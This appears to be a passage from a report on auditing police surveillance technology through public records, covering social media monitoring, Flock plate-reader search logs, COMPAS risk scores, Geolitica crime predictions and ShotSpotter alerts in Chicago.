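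The Intercept (2020) reported that Dataminr, which had privileged access to Twitter's data, passed on tweets about the George Floyd protests to police. The Intercept (2025) found that Dataminr later alerted the Los Angeles police to protests about Gaza. Meta went further than Twitter in January 2023, when it sued Voyager Labs, whose monitoring tool the Los Angeles police had tried. The lawsuit relied heavily on documents from the Brennan Center's records request.

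Some departments keep too few records for an audit like the one in Corvallis. The Brennan Center (2026) first asked Boston's police for records on social media monitoring in January 2020 and published more than 1,000 pages in May 2026. It found that the department's intelligence center has no specific policy on targeting individuals on social media and keeps no central audit trail. Analysts don't have to document their ongoing use of fake accounts.

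Boston's city council has also struggled to control which tools the police use. A 2021 ordinance requires the department to get approval first. The council voted in July 2025 to block software called Chorus, but police kept using it, and in June 2026 they began using another tool, LifeRaft, without approval, according to *Councillor Culpepper raises alarm over new police surveillance tools* (Miller, 2026). Councillors have since proposed a stricter ordinance. The council learned about LifeRaft from the annual report that the existing ordinance requires.

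When EFF asked the sheriff of San Joaquin County, California, about the county's dealings with Pen-Link, the company went to court to block the release, claiming that its product names and prices were trade secrets. Pen-Link agreed to disclose them in a 2025 settlement, which revealed that the sheriff had paid $180,000 for two years of Tangles, a tool for monitoring online activity (Trujillo and Lipton, 2025, *Victory! Pen-Link's Police Tools Are Not Secret*).

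The largest plans are federal. *ICE Deploying Tech to Monitor Social Media Constantly* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that ICE wants to monitor "all social media activities" in the United States in real time and has sought contractors to supply daily summaries of "negative references to ICE." The article summarizes an investigation by *The Christian Science Monitor* and researchers at the University of California, Berkeley. Searching for negative references would select posts for their opinions, so an auditor would have to examine political viewpoint as well as race.

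### Researchers' access to platform data

Police monitoring has continued, but the data needed to check it has become harder for outsiders to get. The keyword reconstruction depended on tweets that the software had not flagged. In 2023 Twitter (now X) ended most free access to its data, including a program for academics. The next year Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool that journalists and researchers used to follow public posts. The European Union now requires the largest platforms to share data with approved researchers, but only for studying risks within the EU, which is little help in auditing an American police department.

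An auditor without the unflagged posts can count, map and read the results, but can't reliably narrow down the keywords. It therefore makes sense to ask the agency for the column of matched terms, each search's settings and the dates it ran. Corvallis released two months of matched terms without objecting.

This will not work for every product. Dataminr says it uses artificial intelligence to detect "high-impact events," according to a StateScoop article about more than 700,000 pages of records from the police in Washington, D.C. Software of that kind may have no list of keywords to release or reconstruct. An auditor would have to judge it by the alerts it sent, as the researchers did with LE Terms. With the text and time of each alert, the auditor could count how many concerned a crime and how many concerned a lawful protest, and check whether police already knew about the event from a 911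 call.

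## Auditing how officers use plate readers from search logs

Reporters and advocacy groups have examined police searches of plate-reader databases far more closely than anyone has examined the Corvallis use logs. Nearly all of this work concerns Flock Safety, whose images were at issue in Boulder and Skagit County. By August 2026, more than 6,000 agencies in 49 states could search Flock's database, which drew on over 120,000 cameras, according to WDRB's *Flock alters system tracking transparency while shadow of alleged misuse cases expands*.

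### One town's log, thousands of departments

*Leaving the Door Wide Open* (2025), from the University of Washington Center for Human Rights, explains that Flock gives each police customer two logs of searches a month. The "Organization Audit" lists searches by the agency's own officers, and the "Network Audit" lists searches of the agency's cameras by everyone else. Each entry gives the officer's name and agency, the time of the search, the period it covered, the number of camera networks and cameras searched, the plate or partial plate, the stated reason, any case number, and filters such as the make of car. Neither log includes what the search found.

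An agency can share its cameras with chosen departments, its whole state or the whole country. When an officer runs a nationwide search, Flock records it in the Network Audit of every agency whose cameras the search covered. About 75% of Flock's police customers share nationally, according to the ACLU of Oregon. A town with three cameras can therefore hold a record of searches by departments a thousand miles away, and anyone who gets that record under the town's public records law can read them. For example, an Illinois agency may release a Texas department's searches even if the Texas department would refuse to.

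In May 2025, reporters first used these logs to audit officers' searches. 404 Media obtained the log of a single department, in Danville, Illinois, and found that officers across the country had given reasons for their searches such as "immigration," "ICE" and "ICE WARRANT." The federal immigration agency had no contract with Flock, so it was getting data by asking local police to search.

### EFF's twelve million searches

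EFF filed requests on a much larger scale and assembled records of more than 12 million searches that over 3,900 agencies ran from December 2024 to October 2025. It then looked in the reason field for "protest" and related terms, such as the names of movements and activist groups. When an entry said only "protest," EFF checked whether the date matched a demonstration. It found that more than 50 agencies had run hundreds of searches connected with protests. Nineteen of them, including the police in Little Rock and Tulsa, ran searches that corresponded to the "No Kings" rallies of June and October 2025.

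The hundreds of protest-related searches amount to fewer than one in 12,000 of those EFF collected. The true share could be higher, because officers gave reasons like "investigation," "suspect" and "query" for about 20% of the searches, or some 2.4 million, and outsiders can't tell what those were about. Some of the protest-related searches had a good purpose. Police in Wichita, Kansas, logged 22 under a tip about someone "causing harm during protests," and EFF acknowledges that others may have concerned real crimes. The results show that police used the network around protests, often without naming an offense, but not how often they were watching people who had merely attended.

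A search's filters can reveal more than its stated reason. Police in Tempe, Arizona, ran three searches with the reason "ATL No Kings Protest" (ATL is short for "attempt to locate") and seem to have been looking for any red vehicle in a certain period. Such a search covers everyone whose red vehicle the cameras recorded in that period, whatever the officer's purpose.

In a separate analysis, EFF found that more than 80 agencies had used terms such as "roma" and an ethnic slur for Romani people in hundreds of searches, many of which mentioned no suspected crime. The unreliability of the reason field matters less here because the officers' wording is itself the evidence of prejudice.

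### Immigration searches in Washington State

In July 2025 the University of Washington researchers asked 48 agencies in the state for both kinds of log and for the settings that list whom each agency shares its cameras with. They had received records from 35 when they published in October. With the settings, the researchers could compare who was supposed to have access with who had actually searched.

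The researchers identified Border Patrol searches by the agency name, which takes no interpretation. At least eight departments had shared their cameras directly with the Border Patrol. Its searches appeared in the logs of at least ten others, although their settings didn't list the agency. The Border Patrol searched the data of at least 17 Washington agencies thousands of times between May and August 2025. Some of the stated reasons were crimes, such as narcotics trafficking, and others were as vague as "targeting."

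The researchers looked for words like "ICE" and "immigration" in the reason field to find searches that local officers had run for federal agents. A user at the Yakima County sheriff's office had entered "ICE" for two searches on May 23, 2025. The county's log showed that each search covered 89 networks but not which ones, and the researchers found matching entries in the logs of at least ten other agencies. State law restricts local police from helping with civil immigration enforcement, and the University of Washington Center for Human Rights concluded that the county had "almost certainly" violated it. The word "ICE" alone doesn't support that conclusion, because ICE also investigates crimes. To settle the question, the sheriff's office would have to say what the case was.

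The logs also covered different months. Kittitas County was one of only three agencies whose logs showed no immigration-related searches by outsiders, but its log covered July 2025 alone, while Renton's covered January to August.

Flock Safety replied a day later, in its *Statement in Response to Recent Reports* (2025), that the report contained "mischaracterizations and factual errors" and that the researchers had never asked the company for information. Asking would have been sensible, particularly because they could not explain why Renton's log recorded searches of up to 6,511 networks when its settings listed 91 organizations whose cameras it could search. But police in Renton, Auburn and Lakewood told Government Technology that they had learned of the Border Patrol's searches from the researchers, even though Auburn and Lakewood had the agency in their own sharing settings.

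RANGE Media's *'Alien.' 'Ice pick-up.' 'immigration violation.'* (2025), for which the university researchers analyzed the data, reports that Spokane County's log showed more than 1,000 immigration searches of the county's cameras in the first half of 2025. "ICE" was the only reason given for more than 700 of them.

### "idk" and Chicago

*The High Crime of “LMAO”* (Alajaji and Maass, 2026), an analysis EFF published in September 2026, examined the reasons officers entered for license plate searches, looking for jokes, nonsense and uninformative words. A Goshen police officer searched 6,474 networks, with data from 82,413 cameras, and gave the reason as "idk." Other officers entered "LMAO" or random letters. According to TechSpot's *Records show police justified Flock license plate searches* (2026), the logs came from public records requests and the entries date from about 2023 to 2026. Landymore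 (2026), in *Cops Are Giving Complete Nonsense Reasons to Search Thousands of Flock Cameras*, puts the joke entries in the dozens and entries like "investigation" and "test" in the thousands. The departments EFF contacted had at most "counseled" a few officers.

The jokes are weak evidence of misuse. There are only dozens of them among the millions of searches in EFF's collection, and an officer who types "idk" as the reason for a search may have a legitimate case and no patience for forms. An officer looking up a former partner has an incentive to enter a plausible reason, such as "burglary." The jokes are better evidence of how closely officers are supervised, since an officer who typed "LMAO" presumably didn't expect anyone to read the log.

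In October 2026, *Chicago police accessed Flock camera data despite no city contract* (Kwon, 2026) reported from audit logs that the city's police were using Flock although the city had no contract with the company. This finding did not depend on interpreting the reasons officers gave for their searches. *Chicago mayor's office responds to questions over CPD’s Flock database access* (Kwon, 2026) reports that police ran more than 23,000 searches in three months, or about 250 a day. *Chicago Police Accessed Flock Camera Network Through a City Agreement* (Marquez, 2026) adds that the city council had never voted on the arrangement.

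This count shows heavy use of a system that the council had not approved. It can't show whether the searches were justified, and a police department of Chicago's size could easily have good reasons for 250 searches a day. On October 26, less than three weeks after the first report, the department published draft rules for plate readers and asked for comments, according to Kwon's *Chicago police propose new rules for Flock, license plate readers* (2026).

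### Where the counts go wrong

Officers can write whatever they choose in the reason field, and the system doesn't check it. Publicity may be making the field less informative. After van Pelt's website HaveIBeenFlocked began collecting released logs and making them searchable, 404 Media reported on warnings to police to be as vague as the rules permitted.

EFF points out that an officer can reuse a real case number for an unauthorized search. An auditor could ask the department for a list of case numbers with dates and offenses, and check whether the searches match. This would catch invented numbers and a "homicide" search filed under a shoplifting case, but not an officer who used the number of a plausible case. To catch that, the auditor would have to check whether the plate appears in the case file, which departments can usually withhold under the investigation exemption.

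Keyword searches of the logs can return false matches and miss relevant entries. A careless search for "ice" also matches "police," "vice" and "service," and "roma" matches the name of a city in Texas. Searches also miss abbreviations and misspellings. An auditor can measure false matches by reading a sample of the results. Missed entries are much harder to measure when the subject is rare. If one log entry in 12,000 mentions a protest, a random sample of 500 entries will probably contain none.

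One nationwide search appears in thousands of logs, so anyone who summed the Border Patrol's searches across 17 Washington agencies would count many of them several times. Auditors have to remove the duplicates by matching the agency, the time and the number of cameras. They also have to decide whether to count searches or vehicles. For example, the police in Beaumont, Texas, ran six "KINGS DAY PROTEST" searches for two vehicles.

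Finally, a use log contains the plate the officer typed but no information on whether the cameras read plates correctly. In *Flock Updates Privacy, Accountability, Security, and Transparency Safeguards*, Flock's chief executive, Langley (2026), reports "fewer than 9 human-reported errors for every 1 million alerts." That figure covers only reported errors in alerts, which Flock sends after discarding the readings its software is least sure of. An officer who stops the wrong car may never tell Flock. To measure the error rate, an auditor would have to compare a sample of images with the plate numbers the software extracted, but the images are the records agencies fight hardest to withhold.

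### Following one plate

Logs are most useful for spotting repeated searches, which show up regardless of what the officer wrote. A Milwaukee officer resigned after allegedly tracking a romantic partner and one of the partner's exes nearly 180 times in two months. The two found out by looking up their own plates on HaveIBeenFlocked, according to the Institute for Justice's *Police Have Reportedly Used License Plate Readers to Stalk Romantic Interests*. In Pinellas County, Florida, reporters noticed unusual patterns in a department's audit data, and a deputy was later charged over about 300 searches for a woman he wanted to date, according to the Institute for Justice's misuse tracker (2026).

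Repeated searches of one plate are still only a reason to investigate. HaveIBeenFlocked's *Two Tales of Real-World Flock Abuse* concedes that even 400 searches of one plate with "sus" as the stated reason would not be hard evidence of anything.

A case in Indiana is less clear than the one in Milwaukee. Bob Sklar, a persistent critic of the government and police of North Manchester, found 63 searches of his plate on the site from December 2024 to the end of 2025. The listed reasons included "PATROL" and "Locate." He has not been charged with a crime. The county sheriff's office told reporters that its searches were "to ensure officer safety during traffic stops." Some of the searches went back 30 days, which seems more than a traffic stop would require, but the log can't show an officer's actual motive.

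Sklar had requested records himself. The town acknowledged that police had an alert on his car but would not name the officer, citing officer safety. The sheriff withheld everything under Indiana's investigation exemption. WDRB reports that InvestigateTV journalists could confirm the searches only from the logs of agencies in other states.

### Refusals and missing columns

Six Washington cities fully or partly refused the university's request for logs. Sedro-Woolley said it had never run the reports, so "no records exist," and the other five argued that logs they had not reviewed were not public records. Courts have heard the same custody argument about Flock's images. Flock and its customers defend the network by pointing out that agencies can audit every search, but these cities told requesters that they had not reviewed their logs.

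Reviewing the whole log may be impossible. Van Pelt estimates in *Flock Tells Customers to Disable Nationwide Lookup After Public Records Expose Search* that a town sharing nationally receives about 150,000 entries a week. Reading them at ten seconds each would take ten full-time employees.

In December 2025, Flock executive Chris Colwell wrote to police customers that Network Audits would no longer include officers' names, the plates searched, vehicle details or free-text reasons. He also suggested that agencies consider sharing only within their state for the time being. According to van Pelt's *Flock Decides Cops Can't Be Trusted with Cop Data*, one police department told a requester that names, plates and vehicle details disappeared from the logs on December 11. WDRB found that the free-text reasons were also gone by summer 2026.

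| Field | What an auditor could use it for | Still in the log of outside searches? |
|---|---|---|
| Agency, time, period searched | Finding the heaviest users | Yes |
| Number of networks and cameras | Measuring how widely officers search | Yes |
| Officer's name | Tracing odd searches to one person | No |
| Plate | Spotting repeated searches for one car | No |
| Vehicle description | Finding searches that cover many drivers | No |
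| Reason in the officer's words | Finding protest and immigration searches | No |
| Offense chosen from a menu | Counting searches by type of crime | Yes |
| Case number | Checking that a case exists | Yes, as of December 2025 |

Without these columns, nobody could repeat EFF's protest analysis on new Network Audits, and the Milwaukee victims would have found nothing. A Washington city must still release its logs under the state's new plate-reader law, but it can't release a name that Flock no longer sends it. The requester has to ask the agency that made the search, which still has the full entry. In Indiana, that was the sheriff who refused Sklar.

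Flock told WDRB that activists had used released logs to identify undercover officers and had published their contact information alongside details of active investigations. Nearly 200 law enforcement leaders had complained. These concerns are serious. 404 Media reported that departments had released logs with botched redactions, exposing millions of people whom police had searched for. Van Pelt, who opposes the network, describes a Houston entry that contained a person's name, date of birth, phone number and criminal history. Suspects could also learn that police are looking for them by finding their plates on a public website.

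But the dangers come mostly from publication, and Flock removed the columns from the copy that goes to other police. An agency that owns the cameras now can't tell which outside officer searched them or for whom. The agency could have kept the full log and redacted it before release, as records laws generally require, and held entries back for a few months to protect open cases.

Replacing officers' names with codes may not hide who they are. Flock's public web pages for each agency once gave every officer a fixed identifier, which the company has since dropped. According to van Pelt, his site had worked out who the officers were, presumably by comparing those pages with logs that included names. To prevent this, a department would have to use new codes for each release. The codes would still show whether one officer had made 300 searches for the same car.

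In February 2026, two months after the change, Flock Safety (2026) told California police in an email that every instance of data sharing remained "fully visible at all times" to agencies through the audit logs. Agencies could still see that a search had happened, but they could no longer see who had made it.

### Flock's controls on searches

The same email describes controls from 2025. In July, Flock began blocking searches in California whose stated reason contained certain words about immigration or reproductive health care. In December, it began requiring officers everywhere to choose an offense from a menu based on the FBI's crime categories. Menu choices should be easier to count than free text, but TechSpot reports that many officers choose "other." The word filter may also make logs less complete. Van Pelt says Flock doesn't log blocked searches. If so, an auditor wouldn't see that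 an officer typed "immigration," was blocked, and tried again with "investigation."

On August 13, 2026, after the press documented dozens of officers misusing the system, Langley announced further changes. By the end of the year, all police customers must use Audit Assistance, a tool that flags abnormal activity for an administrator to review, and every search must include a case code. Officers can skip the code in an emergency, but the administrator will see that they did. Flock will automatically suspend users whose activity meets its criteria for abnormal behavior until someone reviews that activity. Agencies can also limit outside searches to chosen offenses, for example allowing them for stolen cars but not for immigration. For new customers, Flock cut the default storage period for images from 30 days to seven, so people will have much less time to request images there.

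Audit Assistance has the best supporting evidence. The sheriff of Bibb County, Georgia, credited it with exposing three deputies accused of tracking people they knew, according to Kantra (2026). It checks behavior, such as searches for one plate under several case numbers, so an officer can't evade it just by typing a better reason for a search. An officer who used the same false case number every time might avoid that check.

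Outsiders can't easily tell how much else the tool misses. Langley's announcement mentions "defined criteria" for abnormal behavior but doesn't list them. There is a fair case for keeping them secret, because an officer who knew the threshold could stay just below it. The ACLU of South Dakota wants an independent evaluator to test the tool, and the evaluator could do that without publishing the criteria.

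The case codes and offense limits depend on officers giving the true reason for a search, so a block on immigration searches stops only the ones officers label as immigration-related. The Record noted that the announcement didn't explain what would prevent an officer from lying.

Flock Safety also argues in *What Happens if a Law Enforcement Officer Misuses the Flock System?* (2026) that publicly reported misuse is rare among more than 140,000 monthly users. InvestigateTV counted more than 70 cases, and internal audits were credited with finding most of them, which supports the company's claim that its logs help catch offenders. But reported cases include only the misuse that somebody noticed. Audit Assistance had been available for 16 weeks, and about a third of customers had adopted it, when Langley linked its reviews to several arrests. If a new tool finds offenders that quickly, earlier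 audits probably missed some.

The reviews should also create new records. A requester could ask each department how many searches the tool flagged, how many officers it suspended and what the administrator decided in each case. Those totals would not name any officer or driver but would show whether anyone is now reading the log.

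## Checking predictions and risk scores against what happened

A researcher usually has to join records from two or more agencies for an outcome audit, because neither a use log nor a result log alone shows whether the software was right.

### Matching outputs to outcomes

The auditor first requests the software's outputs as they stood at the time, for example each defendant's score with its date, or each day's list of predicted crime locations. Current scores are no use, because an agency may have raised a person's score after the arrest that the score was supposed to predict. The auditor then needs later records, such as arrests, crime reports or the codes officers enter after answering a call. A different office often holds these records, and it may have its own reasons to refuse the request.

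Next, the auditor matches the two sets of records, using names and dates of birth for people and addresses and times for places. Redactions that look minor can make this impossible, as with the missing times in Camden County's list of gunshot alerts.

Finally, the auditor decides what counts as a correct prediction and counts the errors. A risk score produces a false positive when it flags someone who is not arrested again, and a false negative when it does not flag someone who is.

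| Measure | People counted | Divided by |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | Flagged but not arrested again | Everyone not arrested again |
| False negative rate | Not flagged but arrested again | Everyone arrested again |
| Predictive value | Flagged and arrested again | Everyone flagged |

The choice of divisor matters because defendants and judges have different concerns about a score. A defendant who will stay out of trouble wants a low false positive rate, which is the chance that the software wrongly flags someone like them. A judge who sees a high score doesn't know what the defendant will do, and so wants a high predictive value, which is the chance that a high score turns out to be right.

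### COMPAS in Broward County

ProPublica, a nonprofit newsroom, published the best-known audit of this kind in 2016. The audit tested COMPAS, the score that the defendant in *Loomis* could not verify. According to ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, the reporters chose Broward County, Florida, because it was a large county that used the score in pretrial release decisions and because Florida has strong open-records laws. In response to their records request, the sheriff's office released the scores of all 18,610 people scored in 2013 and 2014.

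The reporters limited their analysis to the 11,757 people scored before trial. To learn what those people did next, they downloaded about 80,000 criminal records from the county clerk's website and collected jail and state prison records. They matched the files by name and date of birth. Some names and dates were wrong, and the reporters found an error rate of 3.75% in a random sample of 400 cases.

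ProPublica's *Machine Bias* reported that Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS and is now called equivant, said it considered factors such as education and employment but would not share its calculations. The article described scores derived from 137 questions. In its later *Official Response to Science Advances*, equivant said that the risk assessment has only six inputs and that most of the questions measure defendants' needs. An outcome audit doesn't need to settle this, because it tests the scores themselves, but an auditor who finds a disparity can't trace it to a particular input.

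ProPublica counted people as reoffenders if they went to jail for a new crime within two years of their score, leaving out traffic tickets and arrests for missing court. It treated both medium and high scores as "higher risk" because Northpointe's guide said they drew more interest from supervising agencies than low scores did. The final sample had 7,214 people, most of them Black or white.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
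|---|---|---|
| Higher risk, arrested again | 1,369 | 505 |
| Higher risk, not arrested again | 805 | 349 |
| Low risk, arrested again | 532 | 461 |
| Low risk, not arrested again | 990 | 1,139 |
| Base rate | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Predictive value | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica found that among defendants who were not arrested again, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been labeled higher risk. Among those who were arrested again, white defendants were much more likely than Black defendants to have been labeled low risk. When ProPublica used a stricter cutoff that counted only high scores, the gap in false positives grew to three to one.

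Northpointe examined the same data and, in equivant's *Response to ProPublica*, "unequivocally" rejected the conclusion of racial bias. It mainly argued that the scores predicted equally well for both groups. In ProPublica's own results, 63% of the Black defendants and 59% of the white defendants labeled higher risk were arrested again, so the label indicated roughly the same likelihood of rearrest for both groups.

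### Why both claims can be true

The two sides were dividing by different numbers. In 2017 the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova showed that this kind of disagreement is almost unavoidable when base rates differ. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives an equation that holds for any score with a cutoff:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Here p is the base rate, PPV is the predictive value, and FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates. The equation follows from these definitions. Multiplying p by (1 − FNR) gives the share of a group that the score correctly flags. Multiplying that share by (1 − PPV)/PPV, the number of wrong flags per correct flag, gives the share wrongly flagged. Dividing the result by 1 − p, the share of the group not arrested again, gives the false positive rate.

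With the Broward figures, the equation gives:

- Black defendants: 1.059 × 0.588 × 0.720 = 0.448
- White defendants: 0.649 × 0.691 × 0.523 = 0.235

The first number on each line reflects the base rate. Among Black defendants, 1.059 people were arrested again for each one who was not, compared with 0.649 among white defendants. If the score had had the same predictive value (61%) and false negative rate (37%) for both groups as it had for the whole sample, the false positive rate would still have been about 42% for Black defendants and 26% for white defendants, so most of the gap that ProPublica reported would have remained.

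Northpointe could have adjusted the cutoffs to make the error rates match, but then the same label would have meant a different risk for Black and white defendants. If both groups had the sample's overall error rates, about 67% of the Black defendants labeled higher risk would have been arrested again, compared with 56% of the white defendants with that label. A judge would have had reason to read the same label differently depending on race. Only a score that made no mistakes could avoid this tradeoff, and reading the secret formula would not have removed it.

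ProPublica's measure seems more important when a flag can help keep someone in jail, because it describes the people harmed by a mistake. Yet a gap in false positive rates is weak evidence that a formula is biased. When base rates differ between groups, an imperfect score with equal predictive values must have unequal false positive or false negative rates. Chouldechova also points out that fairness is a social and ethical concept rather than a statistical one. Statistics can show how errors are distributed across groups, but not which distribution is acceptable.

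### A mistake in the sample

The economist Barenstein (2019) reported in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* that ProPublica had assembled the sample for its study incorrectly. Barenstein plotted the number of people in the sample by the date of their score. ProPublica's criminal records ended around April 1, 2016, so nobody scored after April 1, 2014, could have had two years of follow-up. ProPublica correctly removed the people with later scores who had not been arrested again, but it kept 998 who had.

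Removing the 998 wrongly included reoffenders lowers the two-year rearrest rate for the whole sample from 45.1% to 36.2%. The rate falls from 51% to 43% for Black defendants and from 39% to 30% for white defendants. The false positive rates do not change, because they depend only on people who were not arrested again, and the mistake added no such people. The false negative rates barely change, because the 998 had nearly the same mix of high and low scores as the other reoffenders.

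ProPublica's main finding therefore still holds after the correction. Northpointe's preferred measure, predictive value, changes more. It drops from 63% to 55% for Black defendants and from 59% to 49% for white defendants, so about half of the white defendants whom COMPAS labeled higher risk were not arrested again. Northpointe had used ProPublica's files for its rebuttal without noticing the problem. Many academics had also used them without noticing it, and the files had become perhaps the most widely used data in research on algorithmic fairness.

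Barenstein could find the mistake because ProPublica had published its data. Auditors can run the same check on their own files before publishing by sorting people by date and looking for a stretch in which everyone reoffended.

### The debate now

The mathematical dispute between ProPublica and Northpointe is largely over. The survey *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) concludes that both were right.

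The debate now concerns whether arrests are a fair measure of crime. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (Cofone and Khern-am-nuai, 2026) objects that reliable data exist on who gets arrested but not on who commits crimes. If police arrest Black residents more readily for the same conduct, part of the difference in base rates comes from the police, and a score can predict arrests equally well for both groups while overstating the danger that Black defendants pose. The equation still holds, but it describes arrests. This weakens Northpointe's defense, because equal predictive value for arrests need not mean equal predictive value for crime.

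Using causal methods on the Broward data, Cofone and Khern-am-nuai also find that race raises a person's score, and that models like COMPAS add to the bias already in the data. They argue that making such a score fairer need not make it worse at predicting what matters, such as violent crime. Their conclusion about where the bias comes from needs some caution because they call the Broward file COMPAS's training data. The file contains scores and court records that ProPublica requested, and Barenstein notes that the data Northpointe used to build COMPAS are not public. Without those data, an audit of released scores can detect a disparity in COMPAS but can't show how much of it comes from the formula and how much from the training data.

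### Crime predictions in Plainfield

Place-based predictions are harder to check because police may act on them. If officers patrol a predicted block and no crime follows, either the prediction was wrong or the patrol deterred the crime. Geolitica, formerly PredPol, said that patrols in response to its predictions made crime less likely.

To answer this objection, an auditor needs to know where the patrols went. The Markup had studied Geolitica's predictions for 38 jurisdictions and asked for patrol data, but nearly every department said it had none or the data were not public. Only Plainfield, New Jersey, the city that had fought Drange's request for gunshot alerts, sent enough data to use. For *How We Assessed the Accuracy of Predictive Policing Software* (2023), The Markup's reporters combined crime reports and patrol records, which they had requested from the police, with predictions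 they had found in cloud storage that Geolitica had left unsecured.

*Predictive Policing Software Terrible at Predicting Crimes* (The Markup, 2023) checked 23,631 Geolitica predictions against police crime records. Fewer than 100 were correct, a success rate below half a percent. Geolitica produced 80 predictions a day, or 23,760 between February 25 and December 18, 2018. Each was for one type of crime, during a shift of just under 12 hours, in a box about 500 feet on each side. The reporters excluded the 129 that coincided with a recorded patrol. They counted a prediction as correct if police later recorded a crime of the same type, in the same shift, within a box enlarged to 600 feet to allow for imprecise addresses.

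| Predicted crime | Predictions without a patrol | Crimes reported | Crimes that matched a prediction | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robbery or aggravated assault | 5,722 | 139 | 20 | 0.6% |
| Burglary | 10,141 | 116 | 8 | 0.1% |

The success rate is a predictive value, so a low one is partly inevitable when the event is rare. Plainfield recorded only 336 crimes of the predicted types over the whole period. If Geolitica had predicted each of them exactly once while making the same total number of predictions, its success rate would have been only about 1.4%. Auditors therefore need to compare the rate with what a simpler method would have achieved.

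By a rough calculation, Geolitica's predictions of violent crime beat chance by a wider margin than The Markup suggested when it judged the software slightly better than picking locations at random. Plainfield covers about six square miles, or some 470 boxes of the size the reporters used, and the period had 594 shifts. If the 139 robberies and assaults had been spread evenly, a random box in a random shift would have had about a 0.05% chance of containing one. Geolitica's rate of 0.6% is roughly eleven times higher. For burglaries, its rate was only about twice what chance would produce.

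But random locations are a weak baseline, because crime clusters in places officers already know. The police chief of Elgin, Illinois, whose department had dropped the software, wrote in a 2019 thesis that many officers thought their own experience led them to similar predictions. An auditor could set a better baseline with crime reports alone, by drawing boxes around the blocks with the most crime in one year and counting how many of the next year's crimes fell inside them.

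The objection that patrols affected the results is weak in Plainfield. Police officials told The Markup that they rarely, if ever, used the predictions to direct patrols and that any overlap was coincidence. The reporters also ran the analysis with the 129 patrolled predictions included, in case the presence of officers had led to more crime reports, and the results hardly changed. There were too few patrolled predictions to test deterrence. At Geolitica's usual success rate, only about 0.25 of the 44 patrolled robbery and assault predictions would have matched a crime, so the lack of matches is not evidence for or against deterrence.

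All police records miss unreported crimes, but counting them would still leave the success rate low. A federal report found that 41% of victims of violent crime had gone to the police. If Plainfield's unreported robberies and assaults had matched predictions as often as the reported ones did, the success rate would rise from 0.6% to about 1.4%.

The result applies to one small city that ignored the software. Geolitica did not respond to The Markup's questions, and it planned to shut down at the end of 2023. SoundThinking, ShotSpotter's parent company, hired Geolitica's engineers but said it had not bought the code behind the predictions.

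### ShotSpotter alerts in Chicago

Gunshot alerts are easier to check than crime predictions because officers go to the scene right away and record what they find. In 2021, the MacArthur Justice Center, a legal advocacy group, used records of those visits to test ShotSpotter in Chicago. It got them from the city's emergency dispatch office under the state's freedom of information act, which avoided any dispute over data held by the company. In 2015, ShotSpotter had urged customers to deny such requests or redact heavily. The dispatch file already linked each alert to its outcome, because officers enter a "final disposition" code when they finish a call.

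MacArthur Justice Center's *Motion for Leave to File Brief as Amici Curiae* (2021), filed in a criminal case in which the defendant challenged ShotSpotter evidence, covers 46,743 alerts between July 2019 and April 2021. The center sorted incident codes by whether the incident could have involved a gun, and resolved doubtful cases in ShotSpotter's favor. For example, it counted every homicide as a shooting and the discovery of an illegal gun as a success, even if nobody had fired the gun. Even so, 88.7% of the alerts led to no recorded gun incident and 85.6% led to no case report, which amounted to more than 60 fruitless deployments a day.

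According to the MacArthur Justice Center's *Research Findings*, Chicago's inspector general examined 50,176 alerts and found evidence of a gun crime in 9.1%. The inspector general also linked more than 2,400 stop-and-frisks to alerts and reported that some officers treated frequent alerts in an area as another reason to stop people there.

ShotSpotter hired the consulting firm Edgeworth Analytics to review the study. In *Independent Analysis of the MacArthur Justice Center Study on ShotSpotter in Chicago*, the firm objects that the codes record only what officers found on arrival. A wounded person may have left for the hospital, or a resident may find a bullet hole the next morning, and nobody goes back to change the code. As a test, the firm looked at 911 calls reporting that a person had been shot and found that only 49% ended with a gun-related code. Edgeworth argues that, by the study's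 logic, the rest would count as unfounded.

This is a good objection to calling the other alerts false. Someone can fire into the air and leave no trace, so a predictive value based on what police found is not the same as the share of alerts caused by gunfire. It is a much weaker argument that the alerts were useful. If the codes had missed half of all gun incidents, as the 911 comparison might suggest, the share of alerts leading to one would double to about 22%, and police would still have found no gun incident after more than three-quarters of alerts.

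The comparison also favors the company's case, since a call about a person who has been shot is much more specific than a sound. Edgeworth acknowledges in a footnote that its 51% can't be compared with the center's figure, because other reports of gunfire make up more than 90% of the relevant calls. A better comparison is with 911 calls from people who say they heard shots. Those calls are in the same dispatch file, so an auditor could calculate how often each kind of report leads police to a gun crime.

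ShotSpotter advertises 97% accuracy, and Edgeworth confirms that this figure is based on customer feedback. The center replies that Chicago's police never complain when an alert leads nowhere, so the company counts those alerts as correct. Flock's count of misreads has the same weakness because it includes only those that are reported. Measuring false alarms properly would require exposing the sensors to a known mixture of gunshots, fireworks and backfiring cars. In a 1999 trial in Redwood City, California, which the center cites, researchers fired test shots but did not count how often other sounds set off the system.

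Edgeworth and the center also disagree about Chicago's placement of the sensors. The sensors covered the 12 police districts with the highest share of Black and Latino residents, which were also the 12 with the most homicides between 2012 and 2021. The locations alone can't show whether race influenced the choice, but they do show which residents lived with the fruitless deployments.

### Chicago after the sensors went dark

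Chicago let its ShotSpotter contract end in September 2024, so auditors could compare the periods before and after. In May 2026 the sociologist Robert Vargas and colleagues published the UChicago Justice Project's *Chicago After Shotspotter*, which used data from freedom of information requests and the city's public data website. They linked emergency response times and violent crime to police beats, then compared beats that previously had sensors with beats that did not.

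In the beats that had lost their sensors, response times for the most urgent emergencies, excluding gunshot calls, improved by an average of 4.2 minutes, about twice the improvement elsewhere. The researchers suggest that officers no longer responding to alerts could answer other calls faster. Violent crime in the same beats fell by 11.3% and homicide by 32.1% between the first nine months of 2024 and the same months of 2025, despite warnings that both would rise.

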